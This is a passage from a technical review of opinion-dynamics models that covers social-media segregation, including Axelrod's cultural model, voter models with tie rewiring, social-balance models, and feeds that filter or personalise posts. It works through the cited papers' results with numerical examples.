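| 60 to 1,000 | 1% to 15% | Many cultures | One culture |
| 1,000 to 20,000 | 0.05% to 1% | Many cultures | Separate groups, each with its own culture |
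| Above 20,000 | Under 0.05% | Many cultures | Some people keep changing ties and never settle |

Letting people cut ties with those they have nothing in common with produces consensus over a wide range of conditions in which fixed ties would have preserved diversity. People whose neighbours share none of their traits can look for new neighbours until they find one who shares some, and traits then spread through these new ties between groups that would otherwise have stayed separate.

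The ties fully segregate only in the third row. This separation also persists under drift, in which traits occasionally change at random. Centola and colleagues compared fixed and replaceable ties in a model with 1,024 people, three features, 100 traits and one random change per 100,000 steps. With fixed ties, the population moved to a single culture. With replaceable ties, the groups kept their members, although a new trait sometimes spread through a whole group.

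The groups last because their members have no reason to look for new ties. Two members who agree on every feature would lose their tie only if they came to share none, which takes a separate random change on each feature before either copies the other. Centola and colleagues put the chance of such a sequence below 1 in 10^40 for 10,000 people with ten features.

This answers Klemm's objection well, but it requires a very varied population. At q = 1,000, 99% of pairs start with nothing in common on any of ten features. Users of one platform who share a language, or a view on even one of ten issues, are much less varied than that. Models with two opinions and changing ties reach separation without so much variety, since a single disagreement can end a tie.

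### Messages that reach everyone at once

In Axelrod's model, one person influences one other person at a time, which fits a conversation better than a post. Marijn Keijzer, Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache changed this in 2018 work that forms a chapter of Keijzer (2022), *Opinion Dynamics in Online Social Media*. In their version, a person sends one trait to all their neighbours at once. Each neighbour decides separately whether to adopt it, with a probability that depends, as in Axelrod's model, on how much they share with the sender.

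More influence can isolate people, because when most of a sender's friends adopt a trait and one doesn't, that friend becomes less similar to everyone who did. The chapter gives an example of four people, each with three two-valued traits. After a single message, three of them are identical and the fourth shares no traits with them.

For four people who all know each other, Keijzer and his co-authors could calculate the outcomes exactly, averaging over all 4,096 starting arrangements.

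| Outcome | One-to-one | One-to-many |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| One person isolated | 13.5% | 21.5% |
| Two against two | 6.4% | 7.3% |

The gap between one-to-one and one-to-many messages is much larger in bigger populations. In 1,000 runs of each version on a grid of 100 people, with eight neighbours each and the same three features, groups of 2 to 99 people survived in 1.6% of runs with one-to-one messages and 49.4% with one-to-many messages. Consensus also became rarer as the population grew, the reverse of Axelrod's result. With one-to-many messages, a person who picks up an outside trait hears every post from neighbours in their own group, so they are more likely to change back.

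The effect depends on friends having friends in common. When the researchers rewired the network so that few friends had any in common, most of the difference disappeared. The result is therefore more plausible for a circle of acquaintances than for a celebrity's followers who don't know each other. The simulations also have fixed ties and no random changes, so they don't show whether the groups would survive Klemm's test.

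### Users who post more when they succeed

Everyone in the models so far is equally active. Horn, Banisch and colleagues (2026), in *Success-Driven User Activity Contributes to Online Polarization*, let activity depend on past success. They count how many times each user has passed on a trait, starting everyone at 1, and choose the next sender with probability proportional to

(success count)^m.

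At m = 0, all users are equally likely to post, as in Axelrod's model. At m = 1, a user with ten times another's count posts ten times as often. The message still goes to one randomly chosen neighbour, who adopts the trait with a probability equal to the overlap between the two users.

Horn and colleagues describe one typical run of each version, with 100 users in a ring, 24 neighbours each, five features and 15 traits. At m = 0 the population reached consensus. At m = 1 it split into two large groups with nothing in common, plus three isolated users. This outcome scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 means two equal and completely different camps. Activity also became very unequal. The most successful user had a count of 217, while half of all users were below 23. Users who were lucky early posted more and so had more success, and these few users drew those around them into separate groups.

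The pattern held over 100 runs for each setting. In Axelrod's version, most runs ended in consensus once users had more than 24 neighbours. At m = 1, most populations split strongly even when everyone was connected to everyone else. Breaking up clusters of mutual friends weakened the splits but didn't prevent them, which suggests that this mechanism depends less on such clusters than one-to-many messages do.

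Homophily and uneven activity produce the two camps in this model without a personalised feed. The software doesn't rank posts or match users with like-minded people, and nobody reacts against opponents. Finding two such camps on a real platform would therefore not be enough to show that its ranking had created them. Horn and colleagues do think a feed could add to the effect, because promoting posts from users who are already popular would give those users the same advantage, even if the feed didn't use information about anyone's politics.

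The weight this result deserves depends largely on m. When Horn and colleagues varied the number of neighbours, splits at m = 0.5 were only slightly more common than in Axelrod's version. They cite research in which people posted sooner when they received more likes, but they don't estimate m from platform data. They also count a success only when somebody adopts a trait, whereas users mostly see likes and shares.

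Their test with random changes provides mixed evidence on Klemm's objection. Polarisation was much stronger at m = 1 than at m = 0, with long periods of deep division, but it rose and fell with the rate of these changes in the same way in both versions. The lowest rate they tested was one change per 400 steps, close to the dividing line of one per 460 that Klemm's formula gives for 100 people. The test therefore provides little evidence on whether the camps would outlast much rarer changes, the kind that dissolve divisions in Axelrod's original model.

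## What happens when people can drop ties to those who disagree?

Spin models in which people can replace their ties predict full segregation more clearly than any other models in the field, even without a feed. But the prediction holds only if people drop ties often enough relative to how often they change their minds, and noise weakens it.

### Copy the friend or drop the tie

*Generic absorbing transition in coevolution dynamics* (Vazquez, Eguíluz and San Miguel, 2007) extends the voter model by letting people drop ties. Each step starts with a randomly chosen person and one of their friends, also chosen at random. If the two agree, nothing happens. If they disagree, then with probability φ the person drops the tie and forms a new one with a random stranger who shares their opinion. Otherwise, the person adopts the friend's opinion.

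At φ = 0 this is the ordinary voter model. At φ = 1 nobody changes opinion, and people replace ties until no unlike tie remains. For values in between, it helps to count what each move does. Suppose a person has four friends, one of whom disagrees. Replacing that tie removes one unlike tie. Copying the friend also removes it, but the person now disagrees with the other three, so the number of unlike ties rises by two. The two moves cancel out when φ × 1 = (1 − φ) × 2, which gives φ = 2/3. With an average of μ friends, the critical rewiring probability is

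φ_c = (μ − 2)/(μ − 1).

Above φ_c, people remove ties to those who disagree faster than they create them, and the network splits into two large components of similar size, one for each opinion. Below φ_c, ρ settles at a positive level and the network stays connected.

The formula correctly predicts that the network splits, but it overestimates the value of φ at which this happens. In simulations with four friends per person and up to 4,000 people, the network split once φ passed about 0.38, rather than the predicted 0.67. The formula assumes that ties between people who disagree are evenly spread, and Vazquez and colleagues attribute the gap to correlations that rewiring creates.

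Below the threshold, a finite population eventually reaches consensus, but only by chance, and the time this takes grows in proportion to the population's size. A million people would need roughly a million rounds, with one turn per person in each. Above the threshold, the population splits much faster, in a time that grows only with the logarithm of its size. In practice, then, a large platform would either stay mixed for a long time or split quickly. Min and San Miguel (2017), in *Fragmentation transitions in a coevolving nonlinear voter model*, found that the mixture can last even longer, for a time that grows exponentially with the population, in a version of the model where people respond nonlinearly to disagreement among their friends.

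The formula also suggests that people with many friends are harder to separate. The threshold rises from 0.89 for ten friends to 0.99 for a hundred, because someone who changes opinion then disagrees with nearly all of their friends. The true thresholds may be lower than the formula gives, as they are for four friends.

The value of φ on a platform is hard to guess, partly because it is a ratio, the number of dropped ties divided by the total number of dropped ties and changed opinions. Someone who scrolls past an opponent's post does neither, which slows the process but leaves φ unchanged. If a thousand such encounters led to five unfollows and one change of mind, φ would be 5/6, or about 0.83. So φ could be high even where unfollowing is rare, as long as persuasion is rarer. The model also assumes that people can always find a like-minded stranger to connect with, which account suggestions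 could make possible on a platform.

### Many opinions instead of two

Holme and Newman had already studied a similar rule with many opinions in their 2006 paper, *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*. Their main simulations had 3,200 people with four ties each on average, and about ten people held each opinion at the start. Every run ended with no ties between people with different opinions, whatever the value of φ, but φ determined the size of the groups. Above about 0.458, the population ended in many small groups. Below that, one group contained a large part of the population and the others were small.

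By a strict definition, both outcomes are full segregation, since several opinions survive and ρ = 0. But a population in which almost everyone agrees and a few small groups live apart is hardly what people fear from social media. (Holme and Newman call every one of these end states "consensus", because everyone agrees with their own friends.)

The thresholds in both models come from simulations and approximations. *Evolving Voter Model on Dense Random Graphs* (2015) proves similar behaviour when people have very many ties, but doesn't establish a sharp transition.

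### People who accept some disagreement

In the voter version, a single disagreement can end a friendship. *Coevolution of Glauber-like Ising dynamics and topology* (Mandrà, Fortunato and Castellano, 2009) describes a model in which people can accept some disagreement. A person is content if at least a share s of their friends agree with them. Someone who isn't content picks a friend who disagrees and, as before, either replaces the tie, with probability φ, or otherwise adopts the friend's opinion. At s = 0.5, opinions change roughly as they do under Glauber's rule without noise. At s = 1, one friend who disagrees is enough to make a person act.

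The table shows where 50,000 people with an average of ten friends ended up, starting from random opinions. The labels come from Mandrà and colleagues.

| Region | Threshold s | Rewiring φ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-0 | Below 0.5, or slightly higher if φ is high | Any | Almost everyone is content from the start; opinions freeze in tiny patches, with ρ near 0.5 |
| A-I | Moderate | Low | Consensus in one connected network |
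| A-D | Moderate | High | Large camps, usually two, in one connected network |
| A-II | High | High | Two separate camps of similar size, ρ = 0 |
| S-0 | High | Low | People keep changing opinions and ties; both opinions stay common and ρ stays high |

Only A-II is full segregation, and it requires both s and φ to be high. If s is high but φ is low, discontented people keep switching sides, which creates new disagreements. If φ is high but s is moderate, people stop replacing ties before the camps have separated.

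The ten-person network shows how they stop. In the touching camps, A, C, F and H each have three like-minded friends out of four, while E and J each have two out of three. Everyone is content at s = 0.6, but E and J are not at s = 0.7. If E then replaces J with B, J has only like-minded friends left, and everyone is content again with two ties between opponents still in place (ρ = 0.13). A, C, F and H have a reason to drop their opponents only if s is above 0.75.

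At s = 1, the critical φ is (μ − 1)/μ, or 0.9 for ten friends, which matches the simulations. This is slightly higher than the 0.89 from the voter formula. Rewiring leaves some people with more friends than others, and those with many friends are more likely to have at least one opponent, so they act more often. When they switch sides, they also create more unlike ties.

Mandrà and colleagues consider camps within one network more realistic than a choice between consensus and complete separation, though they were not trying to describe a particular real case. This seems right for a platform, because a user who tolerates one or two opponents among ten friends has no reason to drop them.

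### Can any amount of rewiring split a network?

Carro, Vazquez and colleagues (2014), in *Fragmentation transition in a coevolving network with link-state dynamics*, found that any rewiring at all splits a large enough network, which is a far stronger result. In their model, however, the two-valued state belongs to ties and not to people. It could be the language two people speak with each other. A tie normally adopts the most common language among the ties next to it. With probability φ, one of the two people instead checks whether the tie's language differs from that of most of their own ties. If it does, they drop the tie and form a new one, in their usual language, with someone chosen at random.

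Without rewiring, large networks of this kind get stuck with clusters of both languages, and neither language takes over. Rewiring removes the ties between these clusters one at a time. In the voter model, copying a neighbour keeps creating new disagreements with other neighbours, so rewiring has to outpace copying to separate the clusters. The majority rule never increases disagreement between neighbours, so even slow rewiring can finish separating the clusters.

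In a network of 2,000 people with ten ties each, the two outcomes were about equally likely at φ = 0.1. The value of φ at which this happens falls roughly as N^−0.42, where N is the population, so it would be near 0.007 for a million people. The split also takes a long time. Carro and colleagues approximate that ties between people who disagree disappear after about (2μ/φ) ln N rounds, where μ is the average number of ties per person. For a million people with μ = 10 and φ = 0.01, that is about 28,000 rounds, or 76 years if each person reconsiders one tie a day.

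Whether this carries over to opinions depends on whether opinions get stuck. They rarely do on random networks. Carro and colleagues cite earlier simulations with 1,000 people and ten ties each, in which the majority rule for people failed to reach consensus in about 0.02% of runs. This fits the consensus region Mandrà and colleagues found at low φ. Opinions do get stuck in networks made of dense communities, as Baldassarri and colleagues showed for two communities, so slow rewiring might well split such networks.

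### Ties that turn hostile

People who fall out don't always lose contact. Pham, Kondor and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social balance on social fragmentation*, keep every tie in place but let it be friendly (J = +1) or hostile (J = −1). The energy, which they call social stress, is

H = −Σ J_ij s_i s_j − g Σ J_ij J_jk J_ki.

The first sum runs over ties and favours agreement between friends and disagreement between enemies. The second runs over triangles and expresses social balance, an idea the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in the 1940s. A triangle is balanced if all three people are friends or if two friends have a common enemy. It is unbalanced if two enemies share a friend or if all three are enemies. The parameter g sets how much balance matters. Opinions and ties both flip at random, and flips that raise the stress become less likely as the temperature falls.

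With 400 people and g = 1, the population abruptly broke into many groups, mostly friendly inside and hostile towards each other, once the number of ties per person passed a critical value. Below that value, most people belonged to no sizeable group of like-minded friends. At low temperature, the groups reached about 20 people when each person had four ties and about 100 when each had eight. Pham and colleagues conclude that a society can avoid this fragmentation only by reducing the number of ties or raising the temperature. But when they reduced g to 0.01, the number of ties hardly mattered, so the conclusion depends on people caring a good deal about balanced triangles.

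If everyone has a tie with everyone else and every triangle is balanced, at most two camps can exist. Burda, Wołoszyn and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship between Heider links and Ising spins*, show that each tie's sign is then the product of two spins, one for each person. A general push towards friendliness, h, acts as the Ising coupling. In their units, the mean-field equation becomes m = tanh(2hm), with a threshold at h = 0.5. Below the threshold, m = 0 describes two hostile camps of about equal size, rather than the disordered opinions it describes in the ordinary Ising model. Above the threshold, one camp outgrows the other.

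When ties between camps are hostile rather than broken, the camps are divided but not fully segregated. These ties still carry influence, because people move away from their enemies' opinions. A feed that hid opponents from each other would therefore weaken one of the forces keeping the camps apart. Hostile ties are also the closest these models come to representing affective polarisation.

In *Balanced and fragmented phases in societies with homophily and social balance* (2020), Pham, Alexander and colleagues modeled people who each held several opinions and were friends if they agreed on most of them. Each person tried to balance only a share of their triangles, which are groups of three linked people. With 400 people and 32 ties each, the population fragmented once that share passed a critical value, and one fifth was enough over a wide range of settings. Adding more issues made fragmentation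 harder, because one change of opinion was less likely to turn a friend into an enemy.

Extra ties hold a population together in the voter model with rewiring, but in the balance models they help to break it up, because each person belongs to more triangles and has more tensions to resolve. A platform that gives its users more ties could therefore push them together or apart, depending on which mechanism is stronger.

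### Have more friends divided society?

Thurner, Hofer and Korbel (2025), in *Why more social interactions lead to more polarization in societies*, used a model with homophily and social balance to explain survey trends. According to Complexity Science Hub's *Researchers find possible cause for increasing polarization* (2025), they combined 30 surveys of more than 57,000 people in Europe and the United States, and found that the average number of close friends rose from 2.2 in 2000 to 4.1 in 2024. They place the model's threshold between three and four close friends. To measure polarisation, they used Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, in which the share of respondents with consistently liberal views rose from 14% in 1999 to 31% in 2017, and the share with consistently conservative views from 6% to 16%.

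They date the sharp rise in both trends to 2008–2010, when social media and smartphones were spreading. But two trends rising together is weak evidence that one caused the other, and the friendship trend is in dispute. *More social interactions, more polarization?* (Völker, Corten and Mollenhorst, 2026) is subtitled "The evidence is not there". Górski, Vaccario and colleagues (2026) agree in *More connections, higher polarization* that the evidence doesn't fully justify the claim, and they point to a long debate about whether friendships have declined.

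Górski and colleagues think more connections could still polarise people, but through weak ties, such as acquaintances, which seem to describe most platform ties better. In data from Spanish schools, networks with more weak ties had more triangles consistent with a status hierarchy, and networks with more of these triangles had more hostility. These are correlations among pupils, so they are suggestive at best. Neither the Pew figures nor the friendship figures measure segregation, and survey respondents' views could become more consistent without any change in who is tied to whom.

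*Homophily-based social group formation in a spin-glass self-assembly framework* (Korbel, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) presents a related model and has data on actual contacts. People in the model can reduce stress by changing an opinion or moving to another group. Below a critical temperature, one large group that agrees and a scattering of people with no large groups are both stable states, and the population stays near whichever it started in.

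They compared the predicted group sizes with 1,239 days of messages in *Pardus*, an online game with 1,000 to 1,600 active players a day, and counted players as one group if a chain of messages connected them. After adjusting the temperature, they got a close match. On the day they show in detail, 1,168 of about 1,300 players belonged to a single group, and the next largest group had seven. The players had clearly not split into two disconnected camps, but the data don't include opinions, so the large group could still have been quite segregated inside.

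### People who move but never change

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling modelled residential segregation with people who can't change type at all. They live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours are of their own type. Stauffer and Schulze (2007), in *Urban and Scientific Segregation*, treat this as a relative of the Ising model in which segregation emerges from residents' wishes, without any outside force. In Ising terms, two people of opposite types trade places instead of one person switching sides. (The "scientific segregation" in the title is between physicists, who ignored Schelling's model for decades, and sociologists, who ignored the Ising model.)

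Some noise strengthens segregation here. Schelling's original rule has no noise, and Stauffer and Solomon, in *Ising, Schelling and Self-Organising Segregation*, note that it has trouble producing the segregation it was meant to explain. *Social applications of two-dimensional Ising models* (2007) describes the usual pattern, in which clusters stay small without noise and large single-type areas form when noise is present but below the critical amount. Presumably people without noise stop moving as soon as their immediate surroundings suit them, much as in region A-0. The details of the rule seem to matter little. Müller, Schulze and Stauffer (2007), in *Inhomogeneous and self-organised temperature in Schelling-Ising model*, found about the same results for several versions between Schelling's and Ising's, and large areas can form whether or not the number of people of each type is fixed.

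Nobody changes type in Schelling's version, so both types always survive, which meets the first condition for full segregation. The second condition fails on a filled grid because the two types' areas have to touch somewhere. Users who keep their politics but move between online communities resemble Schelling's residents, except that online communities don't need to share a border.

### What noise does to the split

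In the voter model with rewiring, a split into two separate camps is permanent (an absorbing state) only if nobody changes opinion at random. Timpanaro (2024), in *Emergence of echo chambers in a noisy adaptive voter model*, describes how camps can reconnect. Someone in one camp changes opinion by chance and now disagrees with all their friends. They replace one of those friends with a stranger who shares their new opinion. That stranger may well be in the other camp, which would connect the two camps again.

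In *Noise in Coevolving Networks*, Diakonova, Eguíluz and San Miguel (2014) added noise to the model of Vazquez and colleagues by having each person adopt a random opinion with probability ε after every turn. Any noise that affects everyone removes the permanent split. In a population of 250 with four friends each, the network's behavior then depends on φ and ε. At φ = 0.8 and ε = 0.0001, the network repeatedly splits into two camps and rejoins. At φ = 0.2 and the same noise, it stays connected and spends long periods near one consensus before moving to the other. At φ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, both opinions stay common in one connected network, apart from an occasional isolated person.

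The first two patterns disappear as the population grows. Half of all random draws leave a person's opinion unchanged, so with 250 people and ε = 0.0001, somebody changes opinion by chance about once every 80 rounds. People often have time to remove all the unlike ties before the next change. Among a million people, about 50 change opinion by chance every round, so new unlike ties appear constantly.

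Both opinions then persist in one connected network, but the network can still be highly segregated. At φ = 0.8 with four friends each, Diakonova and colleagues' mean-field equation gives ρ ≈ 0.0005 for ε = 0.0001, or about 1,000 unlike ties out of 2 million. It gives 0.04 for ε = 0.01 and 0.20 for ε = 0.1. At ε = 1, when opinions are entirely random, ρ is 0.5 for any φ.

Other versions have a similar outcome. In *Emergence of complex structures from nonlinear interactions and noise in coevolving networks*, Raducha and San Miguel (2020) found a phase in which a few ties still join two uniform communities with opposite opinions. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Group Interactions* (2023) describes how noise turns consensus and fragmentation from frozen states into steady states that keep changing.

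With users blocking each other in mind, Timpanaro identified communities from the pattern of ties alone, then checked their members' opinions. With frequent rewiring and little noise, each community had a clear majority opinion, but the network did not break apart. In one version of the model, a person who meets an opponent may replace that tie. In the other, friends of someone who has just changed opinion may drop that person, and communities formed at a lower φ. Having more ties per person made communities less likely in the first version and more likely in the second, so the effect of extra ties isn't settled even among voter models.

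A permanent split can survive noise if the noise affects only some people. When Diakonova and colleagues confined the random changes to a fixed part of the population, the threshold for splitting remained, although some people ended up with no ties at all. The groups in Centola's version of Axelrod's model also survive small random changes, because friends in that model share many traits. But with a single two-valued opinion, one change puts a person at odds with their whole camp. Most users probably change their minds now and then for reasons unrelated to their friends, so for one opinion on a large platform, these models predict camps with a small but constant number of ties between them.

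## What happens when the feed chooses which friends' posts are seen?

When ties are fixed, a connected network can't fully segregate, but a feed that selects posts could still show users only posts they agree with. Most models with such a feed don't produce this outcome. If the feed favours agreeing posts without hiding all the others, it tends to help the majority opinion win. Users are segregated when the feed hides every opposing post, but only because the modeller has assumed that separation.

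The feeds in this section choose which friends' posts users see but don't change who is connected to whom. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), a simulation with language models as users, separates recommending posts from recommending new ties, which the next section covers. The feeds in this section's models also favour agreement by assumption, and a later section covers whether real rankings do.

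### Two ways to model a feed

*Opinion formation on social networks with algorithmic bias* (Peralta, Kertész and Iñiguez, 2021) describes two approaches. In the first, the feed hides some of the friends who disagree with a person. In Ising terms, the coupling between two people is then J if they agree and wJ if they disagree, where w is between 0 and 1.

In the second approach, the platform records which opinions a person has held and pushes them towards the one they have held most. This push is a personal field, like the opposed leanings discussed with the Ising model, but it comes from the person's own history.

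The first kind of feed can only remove influence from other people, whereas the second adds influence that doesn't come from other people and so would affect even a user with no friends.

### Half weight for opposing posts

Suppose everyone in a large voter model is tied to everyone else, and 20% hold opinion A and 80% hold B. In each round, everybody reads one post and adopts the opinion in it. Without a feed, 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the population switches from B to A, and 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% switches from A to B, so the shares don't change.

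If the feed now gives opposing posts half weight, someone who holds B sees A posts count for 0.1 and B posts for 0.8, so the chance of reading an A post is 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. The flow from B to A is 0.8 × 0.111 = 0.089. For someone who holds A, B posts count for 0.4 and A posts for 0.2, so the chance of reading a B post is 0.4/0.6, or 0.667. The flow from A to B is 0.2 × 0.667 = 0.133.

The share of people who hold A therefore falls from 20% to 15.6% in one round, then to 11.3% and 7.6% in the next two. The feed applies the same rule to both opinions, but so few people hold A that two thirds of what they read still comes from people who hold the other opinion.

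| Weight on opposing posts (w) | Flow from B to A | Flow from A to B | Shown posts that cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no feed) | 0.160 | 0.160 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.089 | 0.133 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.057 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

At w = 0.01, only about 1% of shown posts cross between the camps, so a snapshot would look almost fully segregated. Yet camp A would shrink to 1% of users in about 28 rounds. The decline stops only at w = 0, where opinions freeze at 20% and 80%. Shown posts are then fully segregated from the first round, but this is an assumption of the model rather than a prediction, because setting w = 0 means that nobody sees an opposing post.

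The same weight w has a different effect in the Ising energy function. A like tie still adds −J, but an unlike tie now adds wJ instead of J. The gap between them shrinks from 2J to (1 + w)J, which is equivalent to multiplying every coupling by (1 + w)/2. With w = 0.5, a βJz of 1.2 drops to 0.9, below the mean-field threshold of 1, and a lasting majority gives way to an even mix. Even at w = 0 opinions don't freeze, because people in this version compare opinions by also considering the feed each one would bring them.

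### Communities and majorities

In *The effect of algorithmic bias and network structure*, Peralta, Neri and colleagues (2021) found the same dependence on the influence rule. In their model, the feed hides each opposing friend with probability b, so b plays the role of 1 − w. They also include noise, Q, the chance that people switch opinion when everyone they see agrees with them.

Without a feed, the voter rule with noise keeps both opinions common in a large, well-mixed population. When a feed hides friends who disagree, one opinion can dominate. According to the mean-field equation, a majority can withstand the most noise (Q = 0.1) when the feed hides two thirds of those friends.

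In models where people follow the majority of their friends, a feed that hides opponents' posts helps both opinions survive. Suppose someone has 20 friends, 12 of whom disagree with them. Without the feed, they would usually switch. If the feed hides half of the opponents, they see six friends who disagree and eight who agree, so they usually keep their opinion. Since fewer people follow the real majority, noise has more effect and opinions remain mixed.

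Neither result is segregation, because a well-mixed population has no groups to keep apart. Peralta and colleagues therefore also studied two communities with few ties between them. In their equations for the voter model without noise, with equal communities and one tie in 11 crossing between them, a split can last only if the feed hides posts from at least slightly more than half of the friends who disagree with a user. With a weaker filter, everyone ends up agreeing. Under the majority rule, such communities can hold opposed opinions even without a feed, and a strong enough filter can undo the split.

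One test of the voter version used a real network of 973 American political blogs from around the 2004 election, 450 liberal and 523 conservative, and treated links between blogs as social ties. With b = 0.8 and Q = 0.01, the theory predicts a stable state in which 9% of one group and 92% of the other hold a given opinion. The simulations agreed well with this prediction, although some starting opinions led to consensus instead.

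If opinions within each group are roughly independent, about 22% of the ties in this state join blogs that disagree. The feed hides most of these, so about 5% of the ties it shows join blogs that disagree. That is strong segregation, but much of it was already in the network, since only about a tenth of each blog's ties led to the other group before the simulation began.

### Agreeing posts first

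Real feeds usually sort posts and cut off the list, which differs somewhat from giving opposing posts less weight. In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation*, Perra and Rocha (2018) simulated a sorted feed with 100,000 users. An active user posts their opinion, reads a timeline of up to 20 posts, and adopts opinion A with a probability equal to the share of A posts in it. The timeline is drawn from friends' new posts and the posts in the user's previous timeline. Perra and Rocha compared four orders: random, oldest first, newest first, and agreeing posts first.

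When half the users started with each opinion, the split averaged over 100 runs stayed even under all four orders. This average doesn't show whether individual runs stayed even, because neither opinion has an advantage and runs that tipped towards A would cancel those that tipped towards B. The mix of opinions among users' friends is better evidence. On random networks, it stayed about the same as at the start, which would be unlikely if most runs had ended near consensus.

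When A started at 20%, it stayed there under the random and time-based orders. When the feed showed agreeing posts first, A fell to between 6% and 9%, depending on the network, mostly in the first 200 of 500 steps. The drop was largest on a random network where people had similar numbers of friends, smaller on networks with a few very popular users, and smallest on networks with local structure, such as friends who have friends in common.

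Unlike in the half-weight example, the minority survived, even when it started at 1%. The cut-off probably explains the difference. A user with enough agreeing posts to fill the timeline sees nothing else and can't change, while a user with too few also sees the other side. Isolated members of the minority therefore convert, and those with enough like-minded friends are protected. (Perra and Rocha report the opinions of users' friends rather than those in their timelines, so the results don't directly measure the segregation of shown posts.)

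On networks with local structure, clusters of like-minded friends formed even when opinion stayed evenly split overall. These clusters also formed when posts were ordered randomly or by time. When timelines held only five posts, random and newest-first feeds produced stronger clusters than agreeing-first feeds on networks with many mutual friends. Copying neighbours creates patches of agreement even without ranking, much as it does on an Ising grid.

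A feed that favors one opinion has a much larger effect. Perra and Rocha replaced a tenth of the posts available to each user with posts supporting opinion A. By step 500 almost everyone held A, even when only 20% had held it at first. When they replaced only one post in 20, showing users the posts they agreed with first slowed the change on networks with local structure, because clusters of users who held B shielded their members.

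Hiding one side's posts more often than the other's can have a similar effect. Starting from an even split in the voter example, suppose the feed hides 60% of A posts from people who hold B, but only 40% of B posts from people who hold A. The flow towards A is 0.143 and the flow away from it is 0.188, so A immediately starts losing supporters. Peralta and colleagues found that a strong enough imbalance can decide which opinion the whole population ends up with, so this kind of bias produces consensus rather than segregation.

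### A feed that remembers

A feed that responds to a person's history can keep both opinions alive even when people in the minority don't have enough like-minded friends. In *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information*, De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano (2020) studied perhaps the simplest version, in which everyone is connected to everyone else and opinions start at random. At each update, with probability λ, a person adopts the opinion their personal feed suggests. Otherwise, they copy a randomly chosen person.

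The feed suggests +1 with probability

cⁿ / (1 + cⁿ),

where n is the number of past updates that left the person at +1 minus the number that left them at −1. Each update multiplies the odds of the opinion they now hold by c = 1 + δ, so δ measures how quickly the feed learns. With δ = 0.01, someone who has held +1 in 70 more updates than −1 gets odds of about 2 to 1. After a lead of 230, the odds are about 10 to 1. When δ = 0 the feed learns nothing and its suggestions are pure noise.

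Two processes then compete. Early on, chance gives one opinion a small lead, which the feeds amplify. Meanwhile, individual histories diverge, because some people happen to hold +1 more often and others −1. If the lead grows fast enough, everyone's feed ends up favouring the same opinion and the population reaches consensus. If the histories diverge first, some feeds keep favouring +1 and others −1.

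The size of the population matters because chance leads are smaller in large groups, so they take longer to grow. The lead takes about (1/δ) ln(N/2δ) rounds, where N is the number of people and each person has one update per round on average. The histories take about (1/λδ) ln(1 + λ/δ) rounds, however many people there are. The two times are equal at the crossover size

N* = 2δ(1 + λ/δ)^(1/λ).

For δ = 0.01, N* is about 82,000 at λ = 0.2 and about 215 at λ = 0.4. The table also gives the corresponding sizes for a feed that learns almost immediately (very large c).

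| Share of updates from the feed (λ) | N* with δ = 0.01 | Critical size with very large c | Largest majority that can coexist with a minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 519 million | 810,000 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 82,000 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 0.4 | 215 | 88 | 83% |
| 0.6 | 19 | 8 | No limit |

The last column comes from comparing two pulls on someone whose feed always suggests −1. The feed pulls them down with strength λ, and the rest of the population pulls them up with strength (1 − λ)m. They keep leaning towards −1 only if the feed is stronger, so lasting disagreement requires

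|m| < λ/(1 − λ).

At λ = 0.2 this limits m to 0.25, a split of about 63% to 37%.

Chance decides the outcome of individual runs near N*, so it is not a sharp threshold. Below λ = 0.5, a population larger than N* can still reach consensus, because a growing majority may win back people whose feeds had begun to favour the other side. At λ = 0.2, a stricter condition that De Marzo and colleagues derive puts the true crossover at a population of at least about 327,000.

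These sizes are so sensitive to λ that the model can't predict much about a particular platform without a good estimate of λ. With δ = 0.01, halving λ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises N* from the population of a large town to more than that of the United States. Histories also spread slowly, taking about 1,500 rounds at λ = 0.2, or about four years if people reconsider their opinion once a day.

Weak personalisation can speed up consensus. Without a feed, 10,000 people in a voter model need on the order of 10,000 rounds to agree. With λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the collective lead grows large in about 1,300 rounds, and consensus follows soon after.

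### Camps that stay mixed

De Marzo and colleagues call the lasting disagreement "polarized", but the opposing camps are not segregated. Everyone remains tied to everyone else, and people in opposite camps keep copying each other. When the camps are equal in size, half of all ties join people who currently disagree, so ρ is 0.5.

Members of the same camp also often disagree. At λ = 0.2, someone whose feed always suggests +1 holds that opinion only 60% of the time, because 20% of their updates come from the feed and the other 80% come from a population that is evenly split. Two members of the same camp therefore disagree 48% of the time, barely less than the 50% for two users picked at random. At λ = 0.9, a member holds the camp's opinion 95% of the time, but ρ is still 0.5 because ties don't depend on camp.

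This state and ordinary noise both show an even split in a single poll, so De Marzo and colleagues distinguish them by each person's average opinion over time. Under pure noise, everyone spends about half their time on each side, whereas with a feed that has memory, each person keeps returning to the same side.

These permanent camps depend partly on the implausible assumption that the feed counts every update since the beginning equally, which makes old habits almost impossible to reverse. A feed like X's, which uses recent likes and replies as inputs, could adjust much sooner when someone changes their mind. If older updates counted for less, chance might eventually move people from one camp to the other, although this model can't show how often.

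### More than two opinions

*Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model* (Iannelli, De Marzo and Castellano, 2022) extends the model to M opinions. It focuses on feeds that learn fast enough to suggest whichever opinion a person has held most often. The population reaches consensus if λ is below a threshold, while several opinions survive if λ is above it.

The threshold falls towards zero as the population grows, so they conclude that even very weak personalisation prevents consensus if there are enough users. But it falls slowly. When there are far fewer opinions than users (M well below N^(1/3)), the threshold is approximately

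λ_c ≈ 2(M⁵N)^(−1/8).

With 20 opinions, the formula gives a threshold of about 5% for a million users and 2% for a billion, so the threshold falls slowly as the population grows. Even on a very large platform, a feed that controlled 1% of people's opinion changes could therefore be too weak to prevent consensus. Simulations with 20 opinions support the formula in large populations, but the theory fails when every user starts with a different opinion.

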